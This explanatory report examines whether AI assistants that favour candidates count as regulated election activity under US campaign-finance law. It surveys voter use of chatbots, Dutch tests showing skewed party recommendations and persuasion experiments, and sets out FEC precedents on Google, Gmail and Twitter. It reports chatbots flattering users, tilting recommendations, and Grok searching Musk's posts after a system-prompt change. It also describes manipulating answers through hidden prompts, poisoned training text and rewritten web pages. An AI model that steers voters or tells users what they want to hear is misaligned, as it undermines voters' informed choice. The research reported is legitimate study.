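# When an AI assistant that steers voters counts as regulated election activity

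## What does it mean for an AI assistant to steer voters, and what do election laws regulate?

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and some voters now ask them how to vote. Before California's 2026 primary, Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles County, sent Anthropic's Claude a photo of her ballot and asked whom to choose. Claude at first declined. Taylor then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options, because she wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the mayoral race. Claude then told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a City Council member. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026), first published by The New York Times, describes several other voters like Taylor, including a Baltimore man who spent one hour researching his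 ballot after spending about 20 hours on his previous one.

US election law has familiar categories for leaflets and television advertisements, but not for an AI assistant's answer that gives the same advice. Whether such answers can count as regulated election activity depends a good deal on who caused them to favour a candidate, who paid, and whether a campaign was involved.

### How many voters ask

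Few US adults so far ask AI chatbots for help deciding how to vote. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults from mid-October 2026, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Most of them wanted candidates' positions or a fact check. Forty percent wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to a local news site's account of the same survey (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). That is about 3% of all adults, or several million people, but the estimate is rough because only 427 respondents were using chatbots for election information.

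Company figures appear lower, but they count conversations rather than people. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week some time before the election. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or a few dozen conversations at most, asked whom or what to vote for. Election talk then rose about tenfold. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Users were also much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, where voters have the least other information to check the answer against.

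British and Dutch surveys suggest a similar scale of use. *How AI is shaping elections* (Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen) reports a survey of 2,137 UK adults before the local elections of May 2026, in which 4.5% had used AI to help decide whom to vote for and 14.1% were open to doing so in future. In Scotland, which elected its parliament the same month, *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) found that 7% had used a chatbot for this purpose, and 13% of those aged 16 to 24 had. *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), by the Dutch university consortium AlgoSoc, covers 1,220 respondents surveyed before the parliamentary election of October 2025. One in ten called themselves likely to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. The question covered more than whom to vote for and measured intention, so the Dutch figure probably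 overstates how many people actually sought voting advice from AI.

Voters' stated feelings and intentions about using chatbots are a poor guide to whether they will see AI answers, because some will see them without looking for them. In an April US poll reported in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% said they were not comfortable using a chatbot to help pick a candidate. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a May poll of US registered voters in which only 15% expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, but 62% expected to use Google Search, which often puts an AI-written summary above its results.

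### Steering, and four ways it can come about

Steering here means giving answers that systematically favour one candidate or party, whether or not anyone intended it. A single recommendation isn't enough to show it. Taylor told Claude what she was and what she wanted to prevent, and a friend given the same information might well have recommended Bass too. Assistants also tend to agree with their users. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) followed Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT and called it "a people pleaser". An assistant that recommends conservative candidates to conservatives and progressive candidates to progressives may make both groups overconfident, but it isn't steering in this sense. Steering can be seen only across many conversations, when the assistant favours one candidate or party more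 often than the users' own views can explain.

The law cares how that happened, so it helps to keep four cases apart.

The first is an unintended skew. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority tested several chatbots against established voting-advice websites, which match a voter's opinions to party positions. In 56% of cases the chatbots chose either the far-right Freedom Party or the Labour–Green Left alliance, though 15 parties held seats in parliament, according to Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025). Nothing in the finding suggests that a company intended this, since a company trying to help its preferred party would be unlikely to promote two parties from opposite ends of the political spectrum.

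A company can also steer voters by deliberately tuning its assistant. The nearest real example is Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. An opinion column in The New Republic (2026) recounts an edit to Grok's instructions that told it not to name Musk as a top spreader of misinformation, and a rewrite in July 2025 that encouraged politically incorrect answers. Days after the rewrite, a new version of Grok was searching for Musk's posts before it answered controversial questions, though it is less clear that anyone at xAI had asked for that. Musk was not on a ballot, but the same kind of instruction about a candidate would be the case that matters for election law.

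An example of an arrangement between a company and a campaign has to be hypothetical. OpenAI has been testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and Erikson (2026) warns in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* that chatbots could come to suggest sponsored political content within their answers. Suppose a Senate campaign pays for such content, and the assistant then brings up the candidate's record on jobs whenever a user in the state asks about the economy. The campaign could instead offer the company a favour, or the company could agree to a request without getting anything in return.

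Campaigns already try to improve what chatbots say about them without any such deal. Some publish more material online in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points, and consultants sell advice on how to do it. The company has not agreed to any of this, so any resulting tilt is still an unintended skew on its part, even if the campaign intended it.

The last case is a chatbot run by a campaign or advocacy group. In January 2024 a super PAC launched Dean.Bot, which answered voters' questions in the voice of Dean Phillips, then running against Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. A super PAC is a committee that may raise unlimited sums if it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Dean.Bot ran on OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI soon suspended the developer for breaking its rules on political campaigning. A bot like this openly favours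 a candidate, and its users can be expected to know that if it tells them who runs it.

### How a skew arises

An assistant runs on a language model, a program that learns to produce text from an enormous collection of existing text. The model more easily produces what is common in that collection, so if English-language writing online leans one way on a political question, its answers can too. The company then tunes the model using examples and ratings of good answers, which can reflect the preferences of the people who write and rate them, even if none of them has an election in mind. Erikson adds that someone hostile could plant slanted text where a company is likely to collect it for training.

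Uneven coverage of candidates is probably the most ordinary source of skew, and the hardest to remove. Many assistants search the web before they answer, and they can find only what has been published. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the Times that assistants probably give an edge to candidates who often speak up in local news and online, because their views are easier to find. The Dutch authority found a similar pattern when it repeated its test for the municipal elections of March 2026. The chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones, which have far more material about them.

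Johnson's conversation shows the problem. When he raised immigration, ChatGPT listed several positions taken by the incumbent, Senator Shelley Moore Capito. It had found less detailed material on her challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and said it had avoided assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence. This caution was arguably right, but it left Johnson knowing several of Capito's positions and almost nothing about Anderson's.

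A company that wanted to skew a model's answers would use the same methods on purpose. It could select the training text, or reward the model during tuning for answers that present a candidate favourably. Both take time and affect other behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. Adding hidden instructions is much quicker. Companies place text, usually called a system prompt, before each conversation, where the user normally does not see it, and the model treats it as instructions for the whole conversation. One added sentence can change the answers that millions of people get, and the company can delete it after election day.

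Outsiders cannot easily tell these causes apart. An assistant's answers might read the same whether a tilt towards an incumbent came from heavy press coverage or from a line in the system prompt. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose their sources. Any evidence that the tilt was intended is therefore held by the company.

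### What election law was built to regulate

The main campaign-finance statute in the United States is the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 (FECA), which Congress overhauled in 1974 after the Watergate scandal. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which has six members and needs four votes to act, enforces it in civil cases. The law is mainly meant to keep donors from buying politicians' gratitude and to let voters know who is paying to persuade them. Its terms follow from those two aims, and the example of a print shop can illustrate most of them.

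Suppose the owner of the shop wants a candidate named Smith to win a seat in Congress. If she gives Smith's campaign $500, she has made a *contribution*, which is money or anything else of value given for the purpose of influencing a federal election. If she prints 10,000 leaflets for the campaign for free, she has made an *in-kind contribution*, valued at what the job would normally cost. FECA caps what an individual may give to a candidate and bars corporations from giving to candidates at all, in money or in kind.

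An *expenditure* is spending for that same purpose. If the owner uses her own money to print and mail leaflets reading "Vote for Smith", and never speaks to the campaign, she is making an *independent expenditure* and may spend as much as she likes. Corporations have been allowed to do the same since the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United* (2010).

That category has two conditions. First, the leaflet must contain *express advocacy*, meaning words that call for the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate. "Vote for Smith" qualifies, but "Smith has voted for three tax cuts" generally does not, even if it helps Smith. Second, there must be no *coordination*. If the owner plans the mailing with the campaign, or sends it at the campaign's request, the law treats her spending as a contribution, subject to the caps and bans on contributions. The reasoning is that a mailing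 made to order is worth as much to a candidate as cash.

US *disclosure* rules require campaigns and outside spenders to report to the FEC what they receive and spend, above certain thresholds, and many political advertisements must state who paid for them. Other democracies have similar rules, and Erikson notes that many require political advertisements to name whoever authorised them. Several also cap a campaign's total spending, which US law does not do.

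All of these rules assume something like the leaflet. Somebody decides to back Smith, pays a price that can be looked up, decides on the wording and sends it to people who did not ask for it. That leaves an invoice and a copy that a rival or regulator can read.

Taylor's exchange with Claude had almost none of these features. She started the conversation, nobody paid to show her the answer, and Claude wrote it only after she asked. A neighbour with the same photograph but different politics would have received a different answer, and no one but Taylor had any reason to see hers. The reply cost Anthropic almost nothing, and no one knows how much it was worth to Karen Bass.

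In some ways the exchange looks more like a private conversation between neighbours, which campaign-finance law has always left alone. But an assistant can talk to millions of voters in the same week, with the same habits of speech and the same gaps in its knowledge. A slight preference that would be harmless in one person could sway a close race if it were present in all of those conversations, and no single conversation would reveal it. Taylor's transcript would give a regulator the equivalent of one leaflet, but the regulator still could not tell from it whether the assistant had been steering voters.

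The fit is worse in some of the four cases than in others. A campaign that runs its own chatbot has a budget, a supplier and an open wish to win, much like a campaign that orders leaflets. An arrangement at least involves two parties who agreed on something. A company that tunes its assistant on its own has decided to favour someone, but there may be no separate payment that could be measured. If the skew is unintended, the company hasn't even made that decision, and none of the large sum it spent on the assistant was meant to elect anybody.

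## Do AI assistants favour some candidates, and do their answers change votes?

In tests, AI assistants favour some parties over others, and chatbots can shift people's voting intentions when instructed to. These findings come from different kinds of experiment, and even together they do not show that an ordinary assistant's subtle bias changes enough votes to matter. Researchers have not yet shown that effect.

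### The Dutch tests

The clearest evidence of a skew is still the Dutch data protection authority's October 2025 test, in which 56% of recommendations went to two parties. The authority gave four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French company Mistral's Le Chat) 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025). Every party had the same number of profiles, so if the chatbots had matched each profile to its own party, any two of the 15 parties would together have received about 13% of recommendations.

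Chatbots giving Dutch voting advice recommended the far-right Freedom Party about 30% of the time and the Labour–Green Left alliance about 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). One chatbot ranked one of these two parties first in more than 80% of cases, according to *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) lists four parties, including the Christian Democrats, that the chatbots hardly ever recommended even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

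Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Euronews that one party on each side "kind of sucked up all the votes" in its corner. He attributes this to language models predicting likely text. A large party on the voter's side of the spectrum is a safe guess, and the models are bad at distinguishing parties that agree on most things. That probably explains much of the result but not all of it, because the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, even though it is a fairly young right-wing party with less press coverage.

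Using invented voter profiles limits these findings, because a real voter might ask follow-up questions or rule out the Freedom Party in their first sentence. The skew also did not obviously carry over into the election result. The centrist party D66 won the most votes, although it barely appeared in the recommendations.

The authority repeated the exercise for the municipal elections of March 2026, this time including Claude. Fewer than 1% of the recommendations named a specific local party, according to *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the email and cloud-storage provider Beeble. This is a big omission, because local parties often win a large share of the vote in Dutch towns. It helps every national party at once, so it seems unlikely to be deliberate.

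Better instructions may not fix such problems. Before the same elections, Dutch local media reported that AI-generated voting aids were showing parties that did not exist. Most of the coverage concerned the site keus.nl, whose founder then took it offline, according to the interior ministry memo *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026). The site ran on Claude. The minister wrote in a reply to parliament that answers from such systems stay unreliable even under very strict instructions (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

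### The American tests

Nobody has published a US figure comparable to the Dutch 56%, though American researchers have collected far more data. From July to November 2024, a team at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen leading models almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers. Companies have since replaced those models, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that how strongly the models associated each candidate with particular adjectives changed during the presidential campaign. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent". Harris's scores rose for "charismatic" and "compassionate", and Donald Trump's rose for "competent" and "trustworthy". The team did not claim that the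 change of candidate caused these shifts.

A more lasting finding is that answers changed, to varying degrees, when the user added a line such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". This makes steering harder to measure. Suppose an assistant speaks well of Harris to Democrats and equally well of Trump to Republicans. A test with no stated identity would not detect the tailoring, and in a test that used only Democratic profiles it would look like a lean towards Harris.

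Members of the team are now studying the 2026 midterms with the political scientists Adam Berinsky and Charles Stewart III. According to MIT's notice of Hsu's New York Times story, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, they said it was too early for definitive conclusions about systemic bias or accuracy. They were still working out how to analyse the data with statistical rigour. But Berinsky thought it was clear that voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

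Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. In results published in May 2026, it judged that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) adds that nearly 36% of the election answers contained at least one factual error. An answer with a weak source but no political lean would count as a failure, so the 90% figure does not measure how often the assistants favoured anyone.

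The American party system may also hide the kind of skew that the Dutch authority found. If assistants tend to reduce each side of politics to its best-known party, the effect would barely show in a US general election, where each side has only one major party. The same tendency could do real damage in a primary with nine candidates or in a race for county judge.

Even the direction of a lean depends on the question. *VoteGEO-Bench* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which researchers found a left-progressive lean in US political content, but too much attention to the radical right in answers about European elections. In a study of Swiss referendums, such patterns did not always persist when models were asked about concrete voting decisions. A model that gives progressive answers to a questionnaire will not necessarily recommend the progressive candidate. Researchers have also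 tested assistants in Brazil, where the electoral authorities have banned chatbots from recommending candidates.

### Can a campaign tilt the answers from outside?

Zhang and Xiao's own experiment, from October 2026, tests the consultants' practice of rewriting web pages so that AI answers use them more. They collected the web pages that Google or AI chatbots had returned at the time for questions about the 2024 US presidential election and the 2026 election to Japan's lower house. They then rewrote one page, left the others unchanged, and had a model answer the question again. They measured the gain as the candidate's or party's share of attention in the new answer minus its share in the old one.

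Rewriting a page rarely helped any particular candidate when the researchers didn't specify whom to promote. In the US data, 92% of the pages mentioned both major parties, so a better page could help either. Rewriting worked more often when the researchers did specify whom to promote. Clearer organisation and stronger arguments brought larger gains than adding quotations and statistics or changing the style.

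The user's own politics could matter more than any of this. Telling the model that the user was a partisan created gaps in exposure of up to 11.6 percentage points, more than the gain from rewriting one page.

Campaigns have many opportunities to try to influence chatbots' answers. In the Japanese data, between 25% and 44% of the chatbots' citations went to self-published sites, such as those of parties and candidates, and 1.4% to 3% went to independent institutions, such as government agencies. In the US Google results, the figures were about 5% for self-published sites and 39% for independent institutions, although the two elections differ too much for a close comparison.

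In their experiment, Zhang and Xiao counted every mention of a candidate, including hostile ones, so a candidate could gain exposure by attracting more criticism. They also started from pages that a search had already found, and getting a page found may be the harder part of influencing an answer. A campaign can probably nudge what an assistant tells voters, but it is much less clear that this would win any votes.

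### What happens when a chatbot tries to persuade

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature in December, is the best-known evidence on whether AI assistants change votes. During the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, the study randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The Canadian conversations lasted six to ten minutes. One in 11 voters who talked with the bot supporting Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, switched to him. One in 13 who talked with the bot supporting Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, switched to Poilievre.

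These figures come from a policy brief by the study's lead author, Lin, in *Governing AI Persuasion*. Lin puts the shifts at about 10 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 2 points for television and digital advertising. The effects were smaller in the United States, where about 30% of the immediate effect lasted more than a month. "Switched" refers to what people said they would do, and the researchers did not see anybody's ballot. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and according to Nature Asia (2025), the effects might not recur in a real campaign.

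*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a companion paper in Science, tested opinions on British political issues instead of candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues told models to argue for a set position, then compared participants' views with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points (41%) more than a written message by the same model, which implies roughly 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

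The most persuasive chatbots gave the most information and also the most misinformation, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. So tuning an assistant for accuracy may make it less persuasive.

Later experiments address the objection that changing a survey answer commits people to nothing. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers had AI models urge UK adults to sign a real petition with their name and email address, or to donate money. Across two studies with 14,779 participants, the models succeeded in getting people to act. But the researchers warn that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour do not always go together. A 10-point shift in stated preference may therefore not produce an equal shift in votes.

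Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more persuasive than human experts in text conversations, where a person can't use a friendly face or a familiar accent. That limitation matters less for a campaign deciding whether to deploy a chatbot, because it would be choosing a text tool anyway.

### An ordinary assistant is not trying to win

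All of these experiments represent a chatbot run by a campaign or advocacy group quite well but an ordinary assistant badly, because the researchers told their bots which side to take and had them argue for it throughout the conversation. An assistant with a mild skew might mention one candidate first or give her an extra sentence, and then list her opponent's positions too. If the user asks about something else, it stops discussing the candidates.

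*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT, when arguing for economists' consensus views, persuaded people less if they saw it as politically biased. A lean that nobody notices might therefore have an advantage, because it would avoid that loss of persuasiveness. But it would also give up sustained argument, and that may well reduce its influence more.

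A mild skew could matter most in races where voters know least about the candidates. Someone who asks an assistant to pick between two unfamiliar candidates for county judge has no existing opinion of either, and may simply vote for the one it names. Claude's users asked for this kind of help disproportionately in low-profile contests. No published experiment has measured how often people follow such a recommendation, which may be the most important gap in this research.

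If 3% of voters in a state with four million voters asked an assistant how to vote, in line with the Pew survey, that would be 120,000 people. If they all got answers that leaned the same way and 1 in 100 changed their vote as a result, 1,200 votes would change. At the Canadian rate of one in 11, it would be about 11,000. Most statewide races have wider margins than either figure, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

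### Why the answers do not reveal the cause

Even thousands of test conversations cannot show whether an assistant favours a candidate because of heavy press coverage, deliberate tuning or a paid arrangement if each would produce the same answers. Careful testing can narrow the possibilities. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, studied when Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini refused to answer questions about the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They changed one element of a question at a time, such as "EU election" to "US election", to see whether the response changed. They repeated the questions because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

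They found that the questions the chatbots would answer differed greatly between languages. The code of Copilot's web page suggested that Microsoft had added a separate layer in May 2024 to block election questions. A filter like this can accidentally treat candidates differently, for instance if it recognises only one candidate's name as political.

The method can identify what triggers an answer, but not why a company built the system that way. Stanusch and colleagues note that outsiders have no access to the companies' training data or moderation decisions. Van der Burgt likewise said of the Dutch results that neither his authority nor journalists could work out exactly why a chatbot gave a certain answer.

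Timing can offer a better clue. If an assistant's treatment of a candidate changed overnight while the news about her did not, the company had probably changed something. But this might have been a routine update whose effect nobody there noticed. To tell whether the effect was intended, an investigator would need the company's instructions, test results and internal messages, which only some kinds of audit would provide.

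### What election law can use

Under US campaign-finance law, whether something is a contribution depends on the giver's purpose, not its effect, so free leaflets that persuade nobody can still count. A finding that chatbots change votes therefore cannot by itself make an assistant's answer a contribution, and weak effects would not excuse a company that had made a deal with a campaign. The experiments also don't help set a monetary value on an answer, because they measure its effect on voters and not what it would normally cost.

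The persuasion results are more useful to a legislature deciding what to regulate. They are a good reason to treat a campaign's own chatbot at least as seriously as its television advertisements, but a much weaker reason to apply the same rules to every general-purpose assistant.

In the Dutch tests, AI assistants failed to recommend the Christian Democrats to voters who agreed with them, apparently without anyone intending it. If lawmakers wrote a rule that depended on intent, the party would have no remedy.

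A published test can also change what a company knows. The makers of the four chatbots could plausibly have been unaware before October 2025 that their products were reducing Dutch politics to two parties, but not afterwards. Leaving a known skew in place is not the same as trying to elect someone, since the company may have no good way to remove it. But if its engineers had a working fix and an executive held it back because she liked the result, that would start to look like deliberate tuning.

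## What did US regulators decide when search engines and spam filters were accused of favouring candidates?

Between 2021 and 2023 the FEC dismissed a series of complaints that Google, Facebook and Twitter had illegally helped Democrats, mainly Joe Biden. The complainants objected to search rankings, a spam filter and content moderation, so these cases are the closest US precedents for a biased AI assistant. The commissioners dismissed the complaints mainly because the companies appeared to be acting for business reasons. Under US law such conduct is not a contribution, even if a candidate gains from it.

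All of these complaints failed at the first stage. When someone complains, the FEC opens a Matter Under Review (MUR), and the commissioners vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that anyone broke the law. They investigate only if they find that there is. They therefore decided these cases using the complaints, the companies' replies and public information, without demanding internal documents.

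### Google search and YouTube

In a January 2021 complaint to the FEC (*MUR #7870*), Tony McDonald accused Google of altering its algorithms to help Biden win the 2020 election. He alleged that Google had suppressed pro-Trump podcasts and YouTube channels, and had judged the credibility of news sources with the same aim. If so, Google would have made an illegal in-kind contribution.

McDonald's evidence was thin, consisting of an undercover video in which a Google executive reportedly spoke of preventing "the next Trump situation", a news article about Google's internal lists of news sources, and a Biden policy committee that included at least eight employees of large technology companies. In the FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2022), the commissioners thought it unclear what the executive had meant, and said one remark did not prove a company-wide plan to influence the election. They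 found that the article described how Google assessed credibility and hate speech, and was not evidence that Google wanted to help Biden. The committee was part of a volunteer group of nearly 700 advisers, according to the campaign, and the commissioners said McDonald had not explained how the committee's unnamed members could have used Google's resources to help Biden.

Google explained in detail how its search engine worked. It said that it almost never changed an individual result by hand and used human raters only to check how well its algorithms performed. It applied its rules on deceptive or violent material to everyone, and in 2019 it blocked and removed about 2.7 billion advertisements under them. The commissioners found this account credible and saw no sign that Google had departed from its normal procedures for updating its algorithms.

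On 22 March 2022, the FEC commissioners voted 4–2 to dismiss the complaint. They then agreed unanimously to reconsider, and the final vote that day was 5–1, with only Sean Cooksey against, according to the *Certification* (2022).

### The commercial-purpose test

The FEC based this decision on the commercial-purpose test, which follows from the wording of FECA. The ban on corporate giving covers only contributions, and a gift in money or in kind is a contribution only if the giver acts "for the purpose of influencing any election for Federal office". So a company breaks the ban only if it provides something valuable for an electoral purpose. If it acted for genuine business reasons, the FEC concludes that it had no such purpose, even if a candidate benefited.

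The FEC reasoned this way long before search engines existed. The *First General Counsel's Report* on a later case, MUR 7834, cites a 1976 decision about Penthouse magazine. Its publisher had promoted an issue containing a controversial article about Jimmy Carter, and the commissioners accepted that the aim was to sell magazines.

Michael Moore's 2004 documentary *Fahrenheit 9/11* was a harder case. It attacked President George W. Bush and reached cinemas less than five months before he stood for re-election. Moore sometimes said he hoped it would influence the election, and at other times called it simply a contribution to his body of work. The FEC's lawyers concluded in their *First General Counsel's Report* that selling the film was genuine commercial activity, whatever it contained. Their second ground was that the film did not expressly call for Bush's defeat. The commissioners voted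 6–0 in favour of Moore and the companies, according to the FEC's *MUR #5474* case page. They did not have to choose between the two grounds, although the FEC has since cited the case for the commercial one. On that reading, an activity with a political motive can still count as commercial, at least when it involves selling a product.

Defending a company's reputation also counts as a business reason. Linda McMahon, a Senate candidate, owned World Wrestling Entertainment and had been its chief executive. After a newspaper ran a negative article about her, a senior vice-president of the company asked it for a retraction. A retraction would have helped McMahon's campaign, but the FEC accepted that the company was only defending its business.

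In 2018 Microsoft asked the FEC for an advisory opinion, which is the agency's answer to someone who asks in advance whether a plan is legal. Microsoft wanted to offer free extra account security to "election-sensitive" customers, including candidates and party committees, on a nonpartisan basis, and argued that this would protect its reputation. In *Advisory Opinion 2018-11* (2018), the commissioners agreed that it could, partly because a hacked campaign could do lasting damage to Microsoft's brand. The Campaign Legal Center had objected, in *Comments on Advisory Opinion Request 2018-11, Draft A* (2018), that Microsoft did not propose to give its non-political customers the same service for free. After the decision the group warned, in *FEC Opens Door for Corporations to Give In-Kind Campaign Donations*, that other companies could now make gifts to campaigns under the guise of business.

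A company can have a business reason for openly favouring one party. In 2017 a company planned to feature only Democratic candidates in its product and market it to Democrats, because it thought this was the best way to attract users. The FEC concluded that this would not be a contribution. Deliberately tuning an AI assistant to favour one party may therefore not count as a contribution either. If a start-up sells an assistant to conservatives and tunes it to recommend Republicans because its subscribers want that, it may well have a commercial purpose.

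### Gmail's spam filter

McDonald's complaint about Google search failed partly for lack of evidence. The Republican National Committee had much better evidence for its April 2022 complaint about Gmail, because computer scientists at North Carolina State University had measured the spam filter's bias.

The researchers created 102 accounts on Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook and Yahoo Mail, subscribed them to emails from Biden, Donald Trump, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates, and recorded where the messages went from July to November 2020. In accounts where nobody opened or moved anything, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican candidates' emails as spam and 8.2% of Democratic candidates' emails. The other two services marked a larger share of Democratic emails as spam, but by smaller margins. Outlook marked 95.8% of Democratic emails as spam and 75.4% of Republican ones.

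The researchers used other accounts to test how much a user's behaviour affected the filter. Reading the emails had no significant effect. When they moved everything in Gmail's spam folder to the inbox, the gap nearly disappeared, with Gmail marking about 5% of Republican emails and no Democratic ones as spam. When they moved every email in the inbox to spam, the Democratic rate rose to 54.2% and the Republican rate to 83.9%.

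Google objected that the study covered only 34 Gmail accounts, when the service had 1.5 billion users, and used just four accounts to test each kind of behaviour. It also said the researchers had not examined whether senders had authenticated their emails or how other users had flagged the same messages, both of which affect the filter. The researchers acknowledged that they could not control everything, and wrote that they had "no reason to believe that there were deliberate attempts" to influence voters.

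In January 2023 the FEC's commissioners dismissed the complaint 6–0, according to the agency's *MUR #7991* case page. In the FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023), they assumed for the sake of argument that the study proved Gmail's spam filter treated the two parties differently. They still held that a benefit to one candidate was "not dispositive", because a contribution requires an electoral purpose. Google ran the filter to protect its users from malware and scams, which made Gmail more attractive and protected the company's brand. The researchers had found a correlation between a candidate's party and the rate of spam, but had made no finding about its cause.

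The FEC closed the case while admitting that Google had not explained "with any specificity" why its filter sent more Republican emails to spam. Perhaps users had marked more of those emails as spam, or Republican campaigns had set up their mailings badly, but the FEC did not establish whether either explanation was correct.

A US complaint based on tests like the Dutch chatbot ones would probably be dismissed too. Such tests are strong evidence of a disparity, but no evidence that a company wanted to elect anyone. An AI company could reply that it built its assistant to be useful and to sell subscriptions. Judging by the Gmail case, it might not even have to explain the disparity.

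The case left open what happens once a company knows about a skew. The complaint concerned the 2020 election, and the researchers didn't release their study until March 2022, so the commissioners did not consider whether Google might be keeping a known bias because it liked the result.

### Letting campaign emails through

While that complaint was pending, Google asked the FEC whether it could run a pilot programme that let political committees' bulk emails skip Gmail's usual spam detection. Candidates' committees, party committees and leadership PACs (committees that politicians set up to support other candidates) would be able to apply. Google would place a prominent notice on each sender's first message to ask users whether they wanted more. Later messages would reach the inbox unless the user opted out or marked them as spam. Google would charge nothing and offer both parties the same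 terms.

In *Advisory Opinion 2022-14* (2022), the FEC majority compared Google's plan for Gmail with two older ones. In 1996 the FEC had refused to let CompuServe, an early online service, give candidates free accounts that most other users paid for. In 2004 it had told Meetup, a website for arranging local gatherings, that candidates could use its basic service because everyone got it free. The majority thought Gmail was more like Meetup, since Google charged nobody for spam filtering, so the normal price was zero. Google would treat campaigns differently from other bulk senders, but it had commercial reasons. It wanted to protect its brand and gather data on features it might later extend to others. If Google charged other senders for similar upgrades, it could no longer rely on the opinion.

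The rejected alternative, the FEC's *Draft AO 2022-14 (Google LLC) Draft B* (2022), is at least as persuasive. It pointed out that the FEC had never approved a free, enhanced service for a group made up only of political committees. Microsoft's offer had also covered election-related non-profits and vendors. Draft B also said that Google would let campaigns bypass its systems entirely, giving them "unprecedented access" to Gmail users. It suggested that Google may have had political motives, citing a letter from Senator Josh Hawley about bias in Gmail's filter and a Senate bill on the same subject, both from the months before Google's request.

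Only Ellen Weintraub voted for this draft. The majority's version passed 4–1 on 11 August 2022, with Weintraub against and Shana Broussard abstaining (FEC, *Certification*, 2022). The FEC had received more than 2,600 public comments, many from people fed up with political email (Congressional Research Service, *Campaign Finance Policy and Email Spam Filtering*, 2022). Dara Lindenbaum, a Democratic commissioner, sympathised with them and said "I don't want to" before voting yes, but she thought the law and the FEC's precedents allowed the plan (ABC17 News, *Political campaign emails can bypass Google's spam filters*).

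Five months later the commissioners used this opinion as further support for dismissing the Gmail complaint. They reasoned that if Google had a commercial purpose in changing the filter, it probably had one in running it. This inference is weak because Google's reasons for letting campaign emails through in 2022 are a poor guide to why Gmail had sent so many Republican emails to spam in 2020.

The opinion may be more useful to a company trying to correct a bias. An AI company could probably offer every campaign the same free way to report factual errors about its candidate, as long as the company had a business reason and did not charge other customers for an equivalent service.

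### Twitter and the New York Post

Search engines and spam filters mostly run automatically, but in October 2020 managers at Twitter deliberately stopped users from sharing links to New York Post articles based on material from a laptop that allegedly belonged to Biden's son Hunter. The decision came less than three weeks before the election and may have helped Biden. Three complaints followed (MURs 7821, 7827 and 7868).

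The reasoning in the FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2021) depends largely on whether Twitter had followed its own rules. The company already banned hacked material and private information. The head of its site-integrity team swore that federal agencies had warned of hack-and-leak operations before the election, and that Twitter had heard rumours that one would involve Hunter Biden. The published images also showed private email addresses and phone numbers. Users could still discuss the story if they did not share the material. Twitter's head of US public policy swore that she knew of no contact from the Biden campaign before the company enforced its rules.

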